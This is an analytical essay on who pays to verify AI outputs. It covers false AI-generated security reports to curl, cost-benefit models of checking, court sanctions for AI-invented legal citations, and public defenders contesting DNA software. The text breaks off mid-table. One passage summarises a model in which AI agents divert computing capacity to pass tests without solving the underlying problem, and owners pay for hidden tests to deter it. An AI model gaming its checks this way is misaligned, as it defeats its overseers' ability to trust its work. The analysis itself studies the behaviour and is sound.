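# Who Pays for Expert Checking of AI Outputs

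## What expert checking costs and when anyone pays for it

Expert checking means having a qualified person establish whether an AI system or its output is good enough to rely on. AI systems draft court filings, match faces for the police, predict which patients will fall ill and score job applicants at very little cost per result. Finding out whether a result is right often still takes somebody with years of training, whose time costs money. Many of the rules that courts, hospitals and governments apply to AI are based on the assumption that such a person exists and that somebody will pay for the work.

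A small, well-documented case comes from curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have a new AI model look through its code, and the model's report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". A reader who didn't know the code could not tell which of the five were real. Stenberg and his colleagues on curl's security team spent several hours checking them and found one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, according to his account as quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The report was still worth having because it contained a real flaw.

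### Kinds of check and parts of the cost

The curl team checked single outputs. Such a check settles whether one answer is right, and it has to be repeated for every new answer. An expert can instead test a whole system before anyone uses it, by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often, and for whom, it fails. This gives an error rate but doesn't show which future outputs will be wrong. Experts can also monitor a system in use, as the population changes, the developer updates the software, and users start to rely on it in ways that no test covered. An organisation may well need all three kinds of checking. For example, a hospital that tested a prediction tool last year still needs a doctor to judge this morning's alert.

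Expert time is the most visible cost of checking. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each security report to curl occupies three or four of the security team's seven members for thirty minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some members have only about three hours a week for curl. By early July 2025, about one in twenty of that year's reports, by no means all of them written with AI, had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability. If false reports take as long to check as true ones, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

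Economists usually convert expert hours into money using wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, prices 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations by multiplying an expert's completion time by the occupation's median hourly wage. Where the expert worked with AI, the recorded time includes prompting, monitoring, waiting for the output, reviewing and correcting it. The median wage probably underestimates the cost of checking, because outside specialists also charge for overheads and the people who can judge a hard case are usually more skilled than the median member of their profession.

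Some of the cost doesn't appear on timesheets. The checker needs access to material such as a forensic program's source code or the records of applicants scored by a hiring tool, and getting it can require lawyers and take months. Staff need training in how a particular system fails. The filing, diagnosis or software release also has to wait until the check is done.

Some of these costs, such as a reviewer's hour on each output, grow with the number of outputs. Others are fixed. A training course or a validation study costs about the same whether the organisation then uses the system a hundred times a year or a hundred thousand times. These fixed costs considerably affect which organisations check.

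### Who can end up paying

The developer (the organisation that builds an AI system and supplies it to others) pays when it tests the system or hires an outside tester, and tries to recover the money through the price it charges. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) pays when its staff review the system's outputs.

Deployers often cannot outsource expert checking, even when they buy everything else from outside. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain this with two variables. Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether an organisation can act on an AI-assisted output, which means checking that it is correct, complete and defensible if challenged later. Responsibility transferability is the degree to which a contract, a professional rule or a working arrangement can shift the blame to somebody else. Where verification cost is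 low and responsibility transfers easily, as in extracting data from documents, a company can buy the function like any other component. An audit firm, however, must be able to defend the opinion it signs, so it keeps the evidence and the review in-house, even though another company's AI may have done the reading. The paper presents a theory with illustrations and does not count how many firms behave this way.

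An affected person is someone who gains or loses by an AI output without having chosen to use the system, such as a defendant, a patient or a job applicant. Affected people pay when they hire their own expert to contest the result. Taxpayers pay when the state supplies an expert to someone who cannot afford one, and they also fund public laboratories and regulators.

It is easy to forget that volunteers also check AI output. Much open-source software depends on people who fit the work around other jobs, and curl shows how bad AI-generated reports can burden them. The project used to pay a bounty of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to the open-source news site LWN, Stenberg thought the money attracted the bad reports, and that senders labelled every one critical because they hoped for the top prize. A sender with an AI model spent almost nothing on a report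 and lost nothing if it was wrong, but the team still had to read it. Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, which people can get around in a day by opening a new account, and public shaming, which helped somewhat. In January 2026 the project ended the bounty.

The remaining possibility is that nobody pays for the check. Any error then goes into use, and whoever it affects bears the loss later.

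### The decision rule

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, an error that nobody detects costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. On average the check then averts a loss of *p·d·L* per output, and society as a whole gains from it when

*p·d·L* > *c*.

The person who decides on the check, however, may bear only part of the loss. A company whose hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant loses a good employee, but the applicant loses the job. If the decider bears a share *s* of the loss, the check pays for the decider only when

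*s·p·d·L* > *c*.

Whenever *c* lies between the two values, checking would benefit society, but a rational decider will not do it. This decision does not result from carelessness, and better information about the risk would not change it.

In an invented example, 5% of outputs are wrong, an undetected error costs $10,000, and checking catches 80% of errors. The expected loss per unchecked output is $500, and checking averts $400 of it. Whoever decides whether to check bears half of any loss, so checking saves them $200 per output. Checking has a fixed cost of $50,000 a year for training and validation, plus $20 of reviewer time per output.

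A small user with 200 outputs a year would pay $250 per output in fixed cost and $20 in reviewer time, $270 in all. That is more than the $200 saved, so the small user does not check, although society would come out $130 ahead on every output, or $26,000 over the year. For a large user with 10,000 outputs the fixed cost shrinks to $5 per output and the whole check costs $25. The large user checks. The two run the same system with the same error rate under the same liability, and only the clients of the large one have any protection. (The figures are made up; crime laboratories have measured how their real costs per case change with caseload.)

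The same figures show how much the share *s* matters:

| Share of the loss the decider bears | Saving to the decider per output | Fewest outputs a year at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 | 132 |
| 50% | $200 | 278 |
| 25% | $100 | 626 |
| 10% | $40 | 2,501 |
| 5% | $20 | none |

In the bottom row, the saving only equals the reviewer's $20, so no volume of work can recover the fixed cost. To get such a decider to check, a regulator has to raise the decider's share of the loss, pay for the check, or require it.

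*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a similar rule for chains of AI agents, built on large language models (LLMs), in which each agent works on what the previous one produced. In these chains, a stronger check is worth buying when its extra cost is no greater than the product of the loss, the probability that the agent has received a corrupted input but adds no error of its own, and the extra share of corrupted inputs that the stronger check detects. The restriction to inherited errors matters because even a perfect check on inputs does little good if most errors arise afterwards.

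The simple rule also has a weakness when applied to a chain, because it treats *p* as fixed when checking changes it. If each step introduces new errors at a rate of 5%, the paper's long-run formula implies that without checks every output eventually becomes corrupted. With a check that catches 80% of inherited errors, the share of corrupted outputs settles at about 6%. Where people build on earlier AI outputs, as lawyers and researchers do, evaluating each output separately will understate what a check is worth.

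The rule also ignores the loss when a check wrongly rejects a good output. A bigger difficulty is that the decider has to know *p*, and the usual way to learn an error rate is to have an expert check a sample. A user too small to afford checking therefore can't learn *p* either, unless someone else publishes a figure that fits its cases.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a reader who can ignore an AI-written paper, trust it, or verify it. Verifying is worthwhile only when the reader has a middling level of confidence in the paper. A reader who expects it to be wrong does better to ignore it, and one who is nearly sure it is right does better to trust it without checking. As verification gets more expensive, this middle range narrows from both ends, and above a certain cost it disappears. Readers then either trust or ignore each paper, and some of what they ignore will be good work, so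 expensive checking can do harm even when no errors get through.

### How the law sets the share

Courts and legislatures largely set the share *s* when they decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes the consequences of the two obvious answers. In its model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe and a risky course of action with help from an AI recommendation. The recommendation may rest on a hallucination, meaning plausible but false material. The expert can verify the recommendation at a cost, and verification exposes a hallucination with some probability below one.

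If the law makes the expert liable, the expert bears the whole loss and checks exactly when society would want it. But the developer then has no reason to invest in extra accuracy, because it isn't liable and can't charge for accuracy that buyers in the model can't observe. In the terms of the rule, putting the whole loss on the deployer corrects *s* but leaves *p* as high as it was.

Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, though a weaker one than would be ideal, and distorts the expert's checking. De Chiara and colleagues find that in many cases experts check too little when someone else is liable for the harm. But an expert who cares about reputation may also check too much. Freed from liability, such an expert starts using AI recommendations that are too unreliable to be worth using, then checks them to protect their reputation. Expert liability is better only where getting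 the expert to check is critical. The case for developer liability is stronger once the technology is accurate enough to do without the check. Improving the system can also make matters worse for a while, if experts stop checking before it is safe to do so.

### What economic models add

Three papers from 2026 build larger theories around the cost of checking. All three are models that derive what people would do under stated assumptions, and none measures how much checking people actually do.

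The broadest account is *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for an outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler flags an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a bet was sound. More experienced experts can foresee outcomes sooner, but they also earn higher wages. If doubling an expert's experience more than doubles the wage, checking costs more with the more experienced expert.

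A task is worth automating when the machine costs less than the human wage, and affordable to check when verification costs less than the budget somebody is willing to spend on it. The two conditions together divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

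As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, but nothing comparable moves them from right to left, so the runaway risk zone fills up. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of checkers to shrink as well, because AI takes over the routine tasks that teach junior staff to judge work. Having AI check AI lowers the measured cost, but Catalini and colleagues assume the two systems share blind spots.

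A deployer in the runaway risk zone will often go ahead without a check. In the model, each deployer bears only a share *s* of the harm from unverified work. Deployers verify less than is socially optimal whenever *s* is below one, and their effort approaches zero as *s* does. Catalini and colleagues add a reason that the simple rule omits: one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that other firms use for free, so even a firm that bears much of its own losses has an incentive to wait for another firm to go first.

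The credibility of this argument depends mostly on its formula for verification cost, which charges the expert's wage over the whole period until the truth comes out. A reviewer who spends an hour on a ten-year forecast is treated as if they had to be paid for ten years. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that the reviewer is answerable for the outcome all that time. That may be true of someone who insures the result, but it is much less plausible for a salaried reviewer. The formula is a large part of why they conclude that most work with slow feedback is uneconomic to verify. They also allow for work that is far easier to check than to do, such as mathematical proofs, but how much work is like this is an open question that can't be settled with their model. They describe their sections on under-supplied verification as sketches, with the full treatment still to come.

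Catalini and colleagues treat the deployer as a single decision-maker, but a hospital or law firm decides through employees, who have their own interests. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the worker and the institution separately. The worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to the AI and, if the AI does it, how much effort to put into checking. The institution sees only the outcome, and it usually has more at stake in success than the worker does.

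Their illustrative numbers show how the worker's interest can differ from the institution's, even when both judge the AI's accuracy correctly. The AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes effort that the worker values at 2 units, and that the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker, so passing on the AI's output unread loses the worker 1.4 units through the ten-point drop in the success rate but saves 2 units of effort, a net gain of 0.6. For the institution, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units. It loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains 0.6 because it also bears some of the burden of the worker's effort, which leaves it 2.0 units worse off.

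Workers in this model do the work manually, delegate it to AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking. A worker's payoff changes linearly with the amount delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight improvement in the AI can move someone abruptly from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. If delegation itself becomes more burdensome as it increases, workers shift gradually, but the same three patterns remain. Among the remedies Huang and colleagues consider, rewarding checking that the employer can observe leads a wider range of workers to check, while buying a better AI system can lower the quality of some workers' output.

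Huang and colleagues connect the model to data in only one place, and the evidence there is weak. They took one clinician's 38 cases from a study of chest X-ray reading and counted a case as a success only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of a panel of experts. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases alone, the AI on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%, in about a third less time than when working alone. From these figures they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The model assumes that a detected error still goes uncorrected if the clinician's own second attempt fails. But the success rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI's output. Huang and colleagues say the exercise shows how to fit data to the model and does not validate it.

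*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds that owners of firms do not always buy too little checking, despite the reasons above to expect it. In Pinter's model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent may divert some of that capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task that earns the agent a score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agent.

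In the first case, diversion harms only the firm that owns the agent, so *s* equals one in the decision rule. Each owner buys verification until the last dollar spent just pays for itself at current wages. When every owner does this, useful production rises across the economy, and firms competing for a fixed number of workers push wages up. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents divert more than any owner expected, and verification achieves less. Because owners don't anticipate this fall in the value of verification, they buy too much of it, and people would be better off if all firms cut back a little.

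If diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm at once, verification protects outsiders, whom the owner does not take into account. This effect leads to too little checking, while the wage effect leads to too much, and the model does not determine which is stronger. Pinter does show that welfare rises if firms start from their own preferred choices and move a little money from AI capacity to verification, keeping total spending constant. The smaller, better-controlled stock of AI does about as much useful work, and the common risk falls. This result requires that a common risk exists, that agents already divert some capacity, and that risk and diversion do not reinforce each other too strongly.

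Catalini and colleagues take wages as given, which rules out the effect behind Pinter's surprising case. Neither paper has data on how large that effect is. It seems unlikely to matter much for a law firm that checks its citations or a hospital that tests a prediction tool, because their checking doesn't change wages across the economy and much of the harm from a mistake falls on a client or patient. In those settings, the plain version of the rule, with *s* well below one, is the better guide.

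## Legal filings written with AI

Lawyers in the United States already have a duty to check what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Judge Katherine Polk Failla held in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that this means, at a minimum, reading the cases the filing relies on. The duty is the same when an AI model wrote the draft. If the lawyer skips the reading, the opposing lawyers and the judge have to do it, because they can't answer an argument without knowing whether its cases are real.

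### A filing in Alabama

On 15 July 2025 Franklin Hollis Eaton, a lawyer for clients suing the owners' association of a motorcoach resort, filed a response to one of the association's motions. Judge Terry Moorer noticed problems with the citations and began to check them. The association's lawyers had noticed too, and before he acted they asked the court to strike the response and sanction Eaton. *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes at length from Moorer's decision of 31 March 2026 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*.

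The court repeated the defence's search and got the same results. Some of the cases did not exist, some citations led to a case with a different name, and some cases had nothing to do with the dispute. The court then checked every citation in the response and found more misstatements of law, which the defence had missed. It twice ordered Eaton to explain himself, but he never dealt with all of the errors.

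Six people on the defence side recorded 218.9 hours on the problem, at rates from $110 to $359 an hour. Their time cost about $56,300, and Judge Moorer ordered Eaton to pay $55,597, nearly all of that cost. Moorer also reprimanded Eaton and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise. The case is more extreme than most because Moorer had many other complaints about Eaton's work.

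Moorer accepted 218.9 hours as reasonable because the court had spent a similar amount of time. At the defence's average rate of $254 an hour, the court's time would be worth about another $55,000. Taxpayers funded that work, and the award does not repay it. The court spent the time checking citations, drafting orders and reading Eaton's replies, because it can't punish a lawyer without setting out the errors and hearing the lawyer's answer.

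Other courts describe the same burden. In a case against Puerto Rico's football federation, the plaintiffs' motions had at least 55 defective citations, which took the court hours to check, according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Over $24K in Sanctions for Alleged AI Hallucinations in Case Against FIFA* (2025). The plaintiffs denied using AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware court discovered the invented authorities itself and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers involved.

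Courts sometimes miss the errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material. Its entry for *Payne v. The State*, a Georgia criminal case, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. Georgia's supreme court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026 and sent the case back.

### How often courts find invented citations

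On 10 October 2026 Charlotin's database contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries and found that people without a lawyer had filed the material in 885 of the American cases and lawyers in 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The worldwide total was about 712 at the end of 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported judges' complaints that the problem was distracting them from the merits of their cases.

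The database counts court decisions that discuss the problem, including those that ended in a warning. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing parties checking filings more closely.

Large awards like the one in *Heimkes* are unusual. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes four federal cases from the first quarter of 2026, including *Heimkes*, in which lawyers had to pay a total of more than $225,000 in opponents' fees. In another of the four, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay over $30,000 in fees and double the other side's costs, plus $15,000 each as punishment. But Vaquill found a sum of more than a dollar in only 158 of the 587 American entries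 involving lawyers. The median of those sums, which include both fines and fee awards, was $3,000. In most recorded cases, opponents probably recover little or nothing for the time they spent.

### The four steps of checking a citation

Checking a citation properly means finding out whether the case exists, whether it says what the brief claims, whether it is still good law, and whether it applies to the client's situation. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains what it takes to catch each kind of mistake. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records and makes some of the tools used for these checks.

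Checking that a case exists takes seconds and requires no legal training. Free Law Project's lookup page takes the user to the case behind a citation at no charge, and developers can have software compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million citations.

Checking a brief's claim about a case requires reading the opinion carefully. Eight of the cases in the *Flycatcher* brief were real but did not contain the quotations the lawyer attributed to them, so confirming only that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. How long the reading takes depends on the length of the opinion and the subtlety of the claim.

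Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each case, to learn whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. With a subscription, this step can be faster than reading the case, but lawyers without one must either pay or search for later decisions by hand. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it with material from more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

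Checking whether a cited case applies to a client requires a lawyer who knows the client. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026), a criminal defense lawyer in Kansas, gives the example of a chatbot that cites a Tennessee ruling to someone charged in Kansas. Davies would have to read the ruling, find out whether its rule also holds in Kansas, and compare its facts with the client's. No legal database contains the client's facts, and a junior colleague who has never met the client may not know them either.

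The *Flycatcher* brief cited 60 cases. If reading each one took fifteen minutes (an assumption, and a low one for long opinions), reading them all would take 15 hours and cost about $3,800 at the average rate in *Heimkes*. That is more than the median sum in Vaquill's count, and a lawyer pays it on every brief, whereas a sanction follows only if somebody notices. By the decision rule in the previous section, a lawyer who cared only about fines would often skip the reading. Looking up whether each case exists would have caught the fourteen cases in that brief that did not, at almost no cost.

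### Where the errors are now

Magesh and colleagues (2025, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026) found that specialised legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. This is the best-known error rate for legal AI, but it is out of date because developers have since replaced or rebuilt the underlying models.

AI tools built for lawyers still invent cases. Charlotin's entries for 28 April 2026 include fabricated case law from one lawyer who used CoCounsel and another who used Lexis's Protégé. In *United States v. Farris*, decided the same month, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. These cases don't show how common the problem is. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced lawyers at a public defender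 office put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM and found problems in 66% of the answers, though "problems" included missing legal nuance as well as falsehoods.

In the most informative newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had AI models write briefs for real cases. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases they cited in making these errors were real.

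If this pattern holds, better models may make fewer errors overall, but the remaining ones will be harder and more expensive to find. A free lookup is enough to catch an invented case, but catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who has read the earlier filings and knows what the client wants.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The legal scholar Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify. In Yuvaraj's account, AI models have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. Because lawyers owe duties of honesty to the court and must stand by everything they submit, they have to verify all of it by hand.

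In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. His reason is that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. One reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the paper has no new empirical evidence, and that practitioners look for gains on parts of a file even where AI is no use for research.

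The argument also lacks a necessary comparison with legal research done without AI. A lawyer who researches a brief without AI has to read the cases too, so using AI does not add that work. It does add time spent on cases that turn out to be invented or useless, and on working out why a model made a claim. Whether this exceeds the time saved is an empirical question.

Controlled trials mostly find that AI still saves some time. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that law students with GPT-4 finished realistic writing tasks 22% faster on average. On a ten-hour task, that is a saving of 2.2 hours, which the student would use up by reading about nine more cases at fifteen minutes each. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises a later trial in which both a reasoning model and a legal tool that retrieves real sources improved the quality of the work on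 most tasks.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the trial most directly relevant to checking. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded, and in debt collection someone still has to review whether the plaintiff's papers justify it. The researchers randomly assigned whether reviewers had help from an AI system built for the task, which highlighted and cited passages in the documents. Reviewers with the system were significantly faster and more accurate. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries did not save time or improve quality.

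A likely explanation is that a highlight takes the reader straight to the evidence, while a reader checking a summary has to go back through the document. If so, the cost of verification depends heavily on how a tool presents its output and need not rise in step with efficiency. Yuvaraj expects it to, but his hypothesis looks wrong for document review, at least with a well-designed tool.

It is more plausible for legal research that ends up in a court filing. The answer may be in any of millions of decisions, and the lawyer has to confirm that nothing important is missing. The students in these trials also faced no judge, opponent or fine, so they may have checked less than a careful lawyer would, which would make the measured savings too large.

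### How the cost reaches clients and opponents

Davies writes that clients now sometimes send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question, such as whether a court can dismiss a charge. Answering the question directly means talking about what happened. If the client wants a lawyer to check each argument in the research, the lawyer can bill for the time. Davies cites a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, in which nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

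Clients can also lose their case because their lawyer skipped a check. In *Flycatcher*, Failla entered a default judgment against the company whose lawyer had filed the invented cases, on the principle that a client is bound by its lawyer's acts. The company had no say in how its lawyer did the research, but it lost the chance to contest the claim.

People without a lawyer have no professional to do the later steps. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 accounts people posted on Reddit of using AI for a legal problem, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority checked the advice by asking several models, and some asked the forum about it before acting. Most accounts do not mention any check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. Comparing models is a weak test because models can share the same mistake.

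When people without lawyers have little money, their opponents have little prospect of getting their costs back. The plaintiffs in *Jarrus v. Governor*, a Michigan case, were too poor to pay filing fees. The judge recognised that a fine might achieve nothing and asked what they spent on AI. One of them paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). A year of that subscription would pay for about one hour of a defence lawyer's time at the average rate in *Heimkes*. This is the more common situation, since people without lawyers account for about 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database.

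### A sole practitioner and a large firm

Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) notes that Steven Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, worked alone. He told another lawyer in the case that he had given up a research subscription because of its "prohibitive cost" and so couldn't verify certain citations. He relied instead on Google Scholar and a cheaper service available through the state bar association. He could have used the big commercial databases free at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time. He put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs but never checked the citations himself.

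Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, checked the brief, sent Feldman a list of the errors and gave him the chance to withdraw it. Feldman asked MacMull to run the corrected draft as well, which MacMull and Judge Failla understood as a request to check its citations for him. MacMull refused. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that Failla later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

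A large firm can spread the cost of subscriptions, training and cite-checking staff over thousands of filings, and it can absorb the cost of a mistake. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani has more than 1,600 lawyers, according to the bankruptcy case quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the firm voluntarily paid more than $55,000 of the other side's fees after invented cases turned up in its filings, and that the judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible but did not sanction the firm. The payment comes to about $34 per lawyer at the firm, while Feldman has nobody to share his $39,000 with.

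Lack of money doesn't fully explain why lawyers file invented cases. Gordon Rees could afford every step of checking and still filed them, which fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that a worker may gain from skipping a check even when the employer loses. Failla did not accept Feldman's excuse. She agreed that not everyone has access to the commercial databases, but pointed out that the case he got wrong in a later brief was a published decision he had already cited correctly. The cost of a subscription matters more for finding out whether a real case is still good law, which puts a sole practitioner with a small caseload at a disadvantage. Charlotin's database does not record the size of a lawyer's firm, so it can't show whether sole practitioners file more invented citations than large firms.

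## Public defenders and the software used against their clients

Most people charged with a felony in the United States rely on a lawyer paid with public money. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court required the states to provide one but left the funding to them. Some states and counties run public defender offices with full-time staff, while others assign cases to private lawyers or hire them on contract. Public money also pays for the police, the prosecutors and the software they use. A defence lawyer who doubts that software's output has to find the money to have it checked in a separate and often very small budget.

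### Caseloads

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county-based defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload in 2007. That maximum, set in 1973, is 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer a year. The National Public Defense Workload Study, which RAND published in 2023, asked experienced defence lawyers how much time each type of case needs today. They settled on 57 hours for a mid-level felony and 248 for a murder that doesn't carry life without parole. At those rates, a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year could handle 36 mid-level felonies or eight such murder cases. The old maximum of 150 felonies leaves less than 14 hours for each.

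Real caseloads can be far higher. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions defenders in Utah with as many as 525 misdemeanours each and some in Louisiana with 1,000 clients, which leaves about two hours per client per year. In July 2025 the federal courts ran out of that year's money for private lawyers who take appointed cases. Those lawyers, and the investigators and experts they had hired, had to wait months for payment.

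### How software reads a mixed DNA sample

Forensic software interprets evidence for police and prosecutors. It includes face recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which interprets DNA samples too faint or too mixed for an analyst to read unaided. According to Jin and Salehi, the developers of one probabilistic genotyping program told researchers that 80% of certified American laboratories were using it, validating it or had bought it.

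A laboratory copies the DNA at a fixed set of places, called loci, and measures the lengths of the fragments. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. A sample from one person shows at most two lengths per locus, and an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's. A sample from three people may show up to six, or fewer if the people share alleles. Copying also adds small false peaks next to the real ones. When there is very little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), and a stray fragment from contamination may look like part of the sample (drop-in).

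The analyst gives the program the sample data and the suspect's profile, and also enters an estimate of how many people contributed and two competing hypotheses. The first might be that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, and the second that it came from two unknown people. The program works out how probable the data would be under each hypothesis and divides one by the other to get the likelihood ratio:

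LR = P(data | suspect and one unknown person) / P(data | two unknown people)

In an invented example, a DNA sample from two people shows four alleles at one locus, A, B, C and D, and each makes up 10% of the alleles in the population. The suspect has A and B. If the suspect contributed, the other person must have C and D, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If two unknown people contributed, they could share the four alleles in six ways, each with a probability of 0.0004, for a total of 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.0024, or about 8.3. Multiplying the ratios for ten independent loci like this one gives a combined ratio of about 1.6 billion.

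Suppose the analyst instead enters three contributors for the same data. The third person's alleles could all be hidden under the others, so the ratio at each locus falls to about 7.1 and the total to about 300 million. A jury would hardly notice the difference, but the settings can matter much more with faint samples. If allele B is missing from the sample, a program that ignores drop-out would rule the suspect out, while one that allows for it would return a ratio above zero, whose size depends on the assumed probability of drop-out. Real programs also model peak heights and can have hundreds of such parameters.

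The likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. Lawyers and judges often confuse it with the odds that the suspect left the DNA, which depend on the other evidence too. The ratio also leaves out the chance that the laboratory or the software made a mistake. If a system wrongly produced a huge ratio for one in every 10,000 non-contributors, a huge ratio would be worth no more than about 10,000 as evidence, even if the report put it at 1.6 billion. Only testing can establish how often such mistakes happen.

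### *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017 police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested both men within a few blocks and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route that one of them, Corey Pickett, had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the swabs from the guns did not meet the criteria for that analysis. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes the defence's attempt to check that result.

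No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecution had to show at a hearing that scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code, the outside software it depends on, and the records of its development and maintenance. Perlin pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications, but he and his colleagues had taken part in such studies, and nobody outside the company had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a non-profit that supported the defence, added that the version used on Pickett's data was newer than all the studies.

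TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. In a declaration opposing disclosure, Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. That is 17,000 hours, or 68 times the workload study's allowance for the whole defence of a murder case.

Cybergenetics did offer to let a defence expert see the code. The two sides proposed very different terms:

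| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
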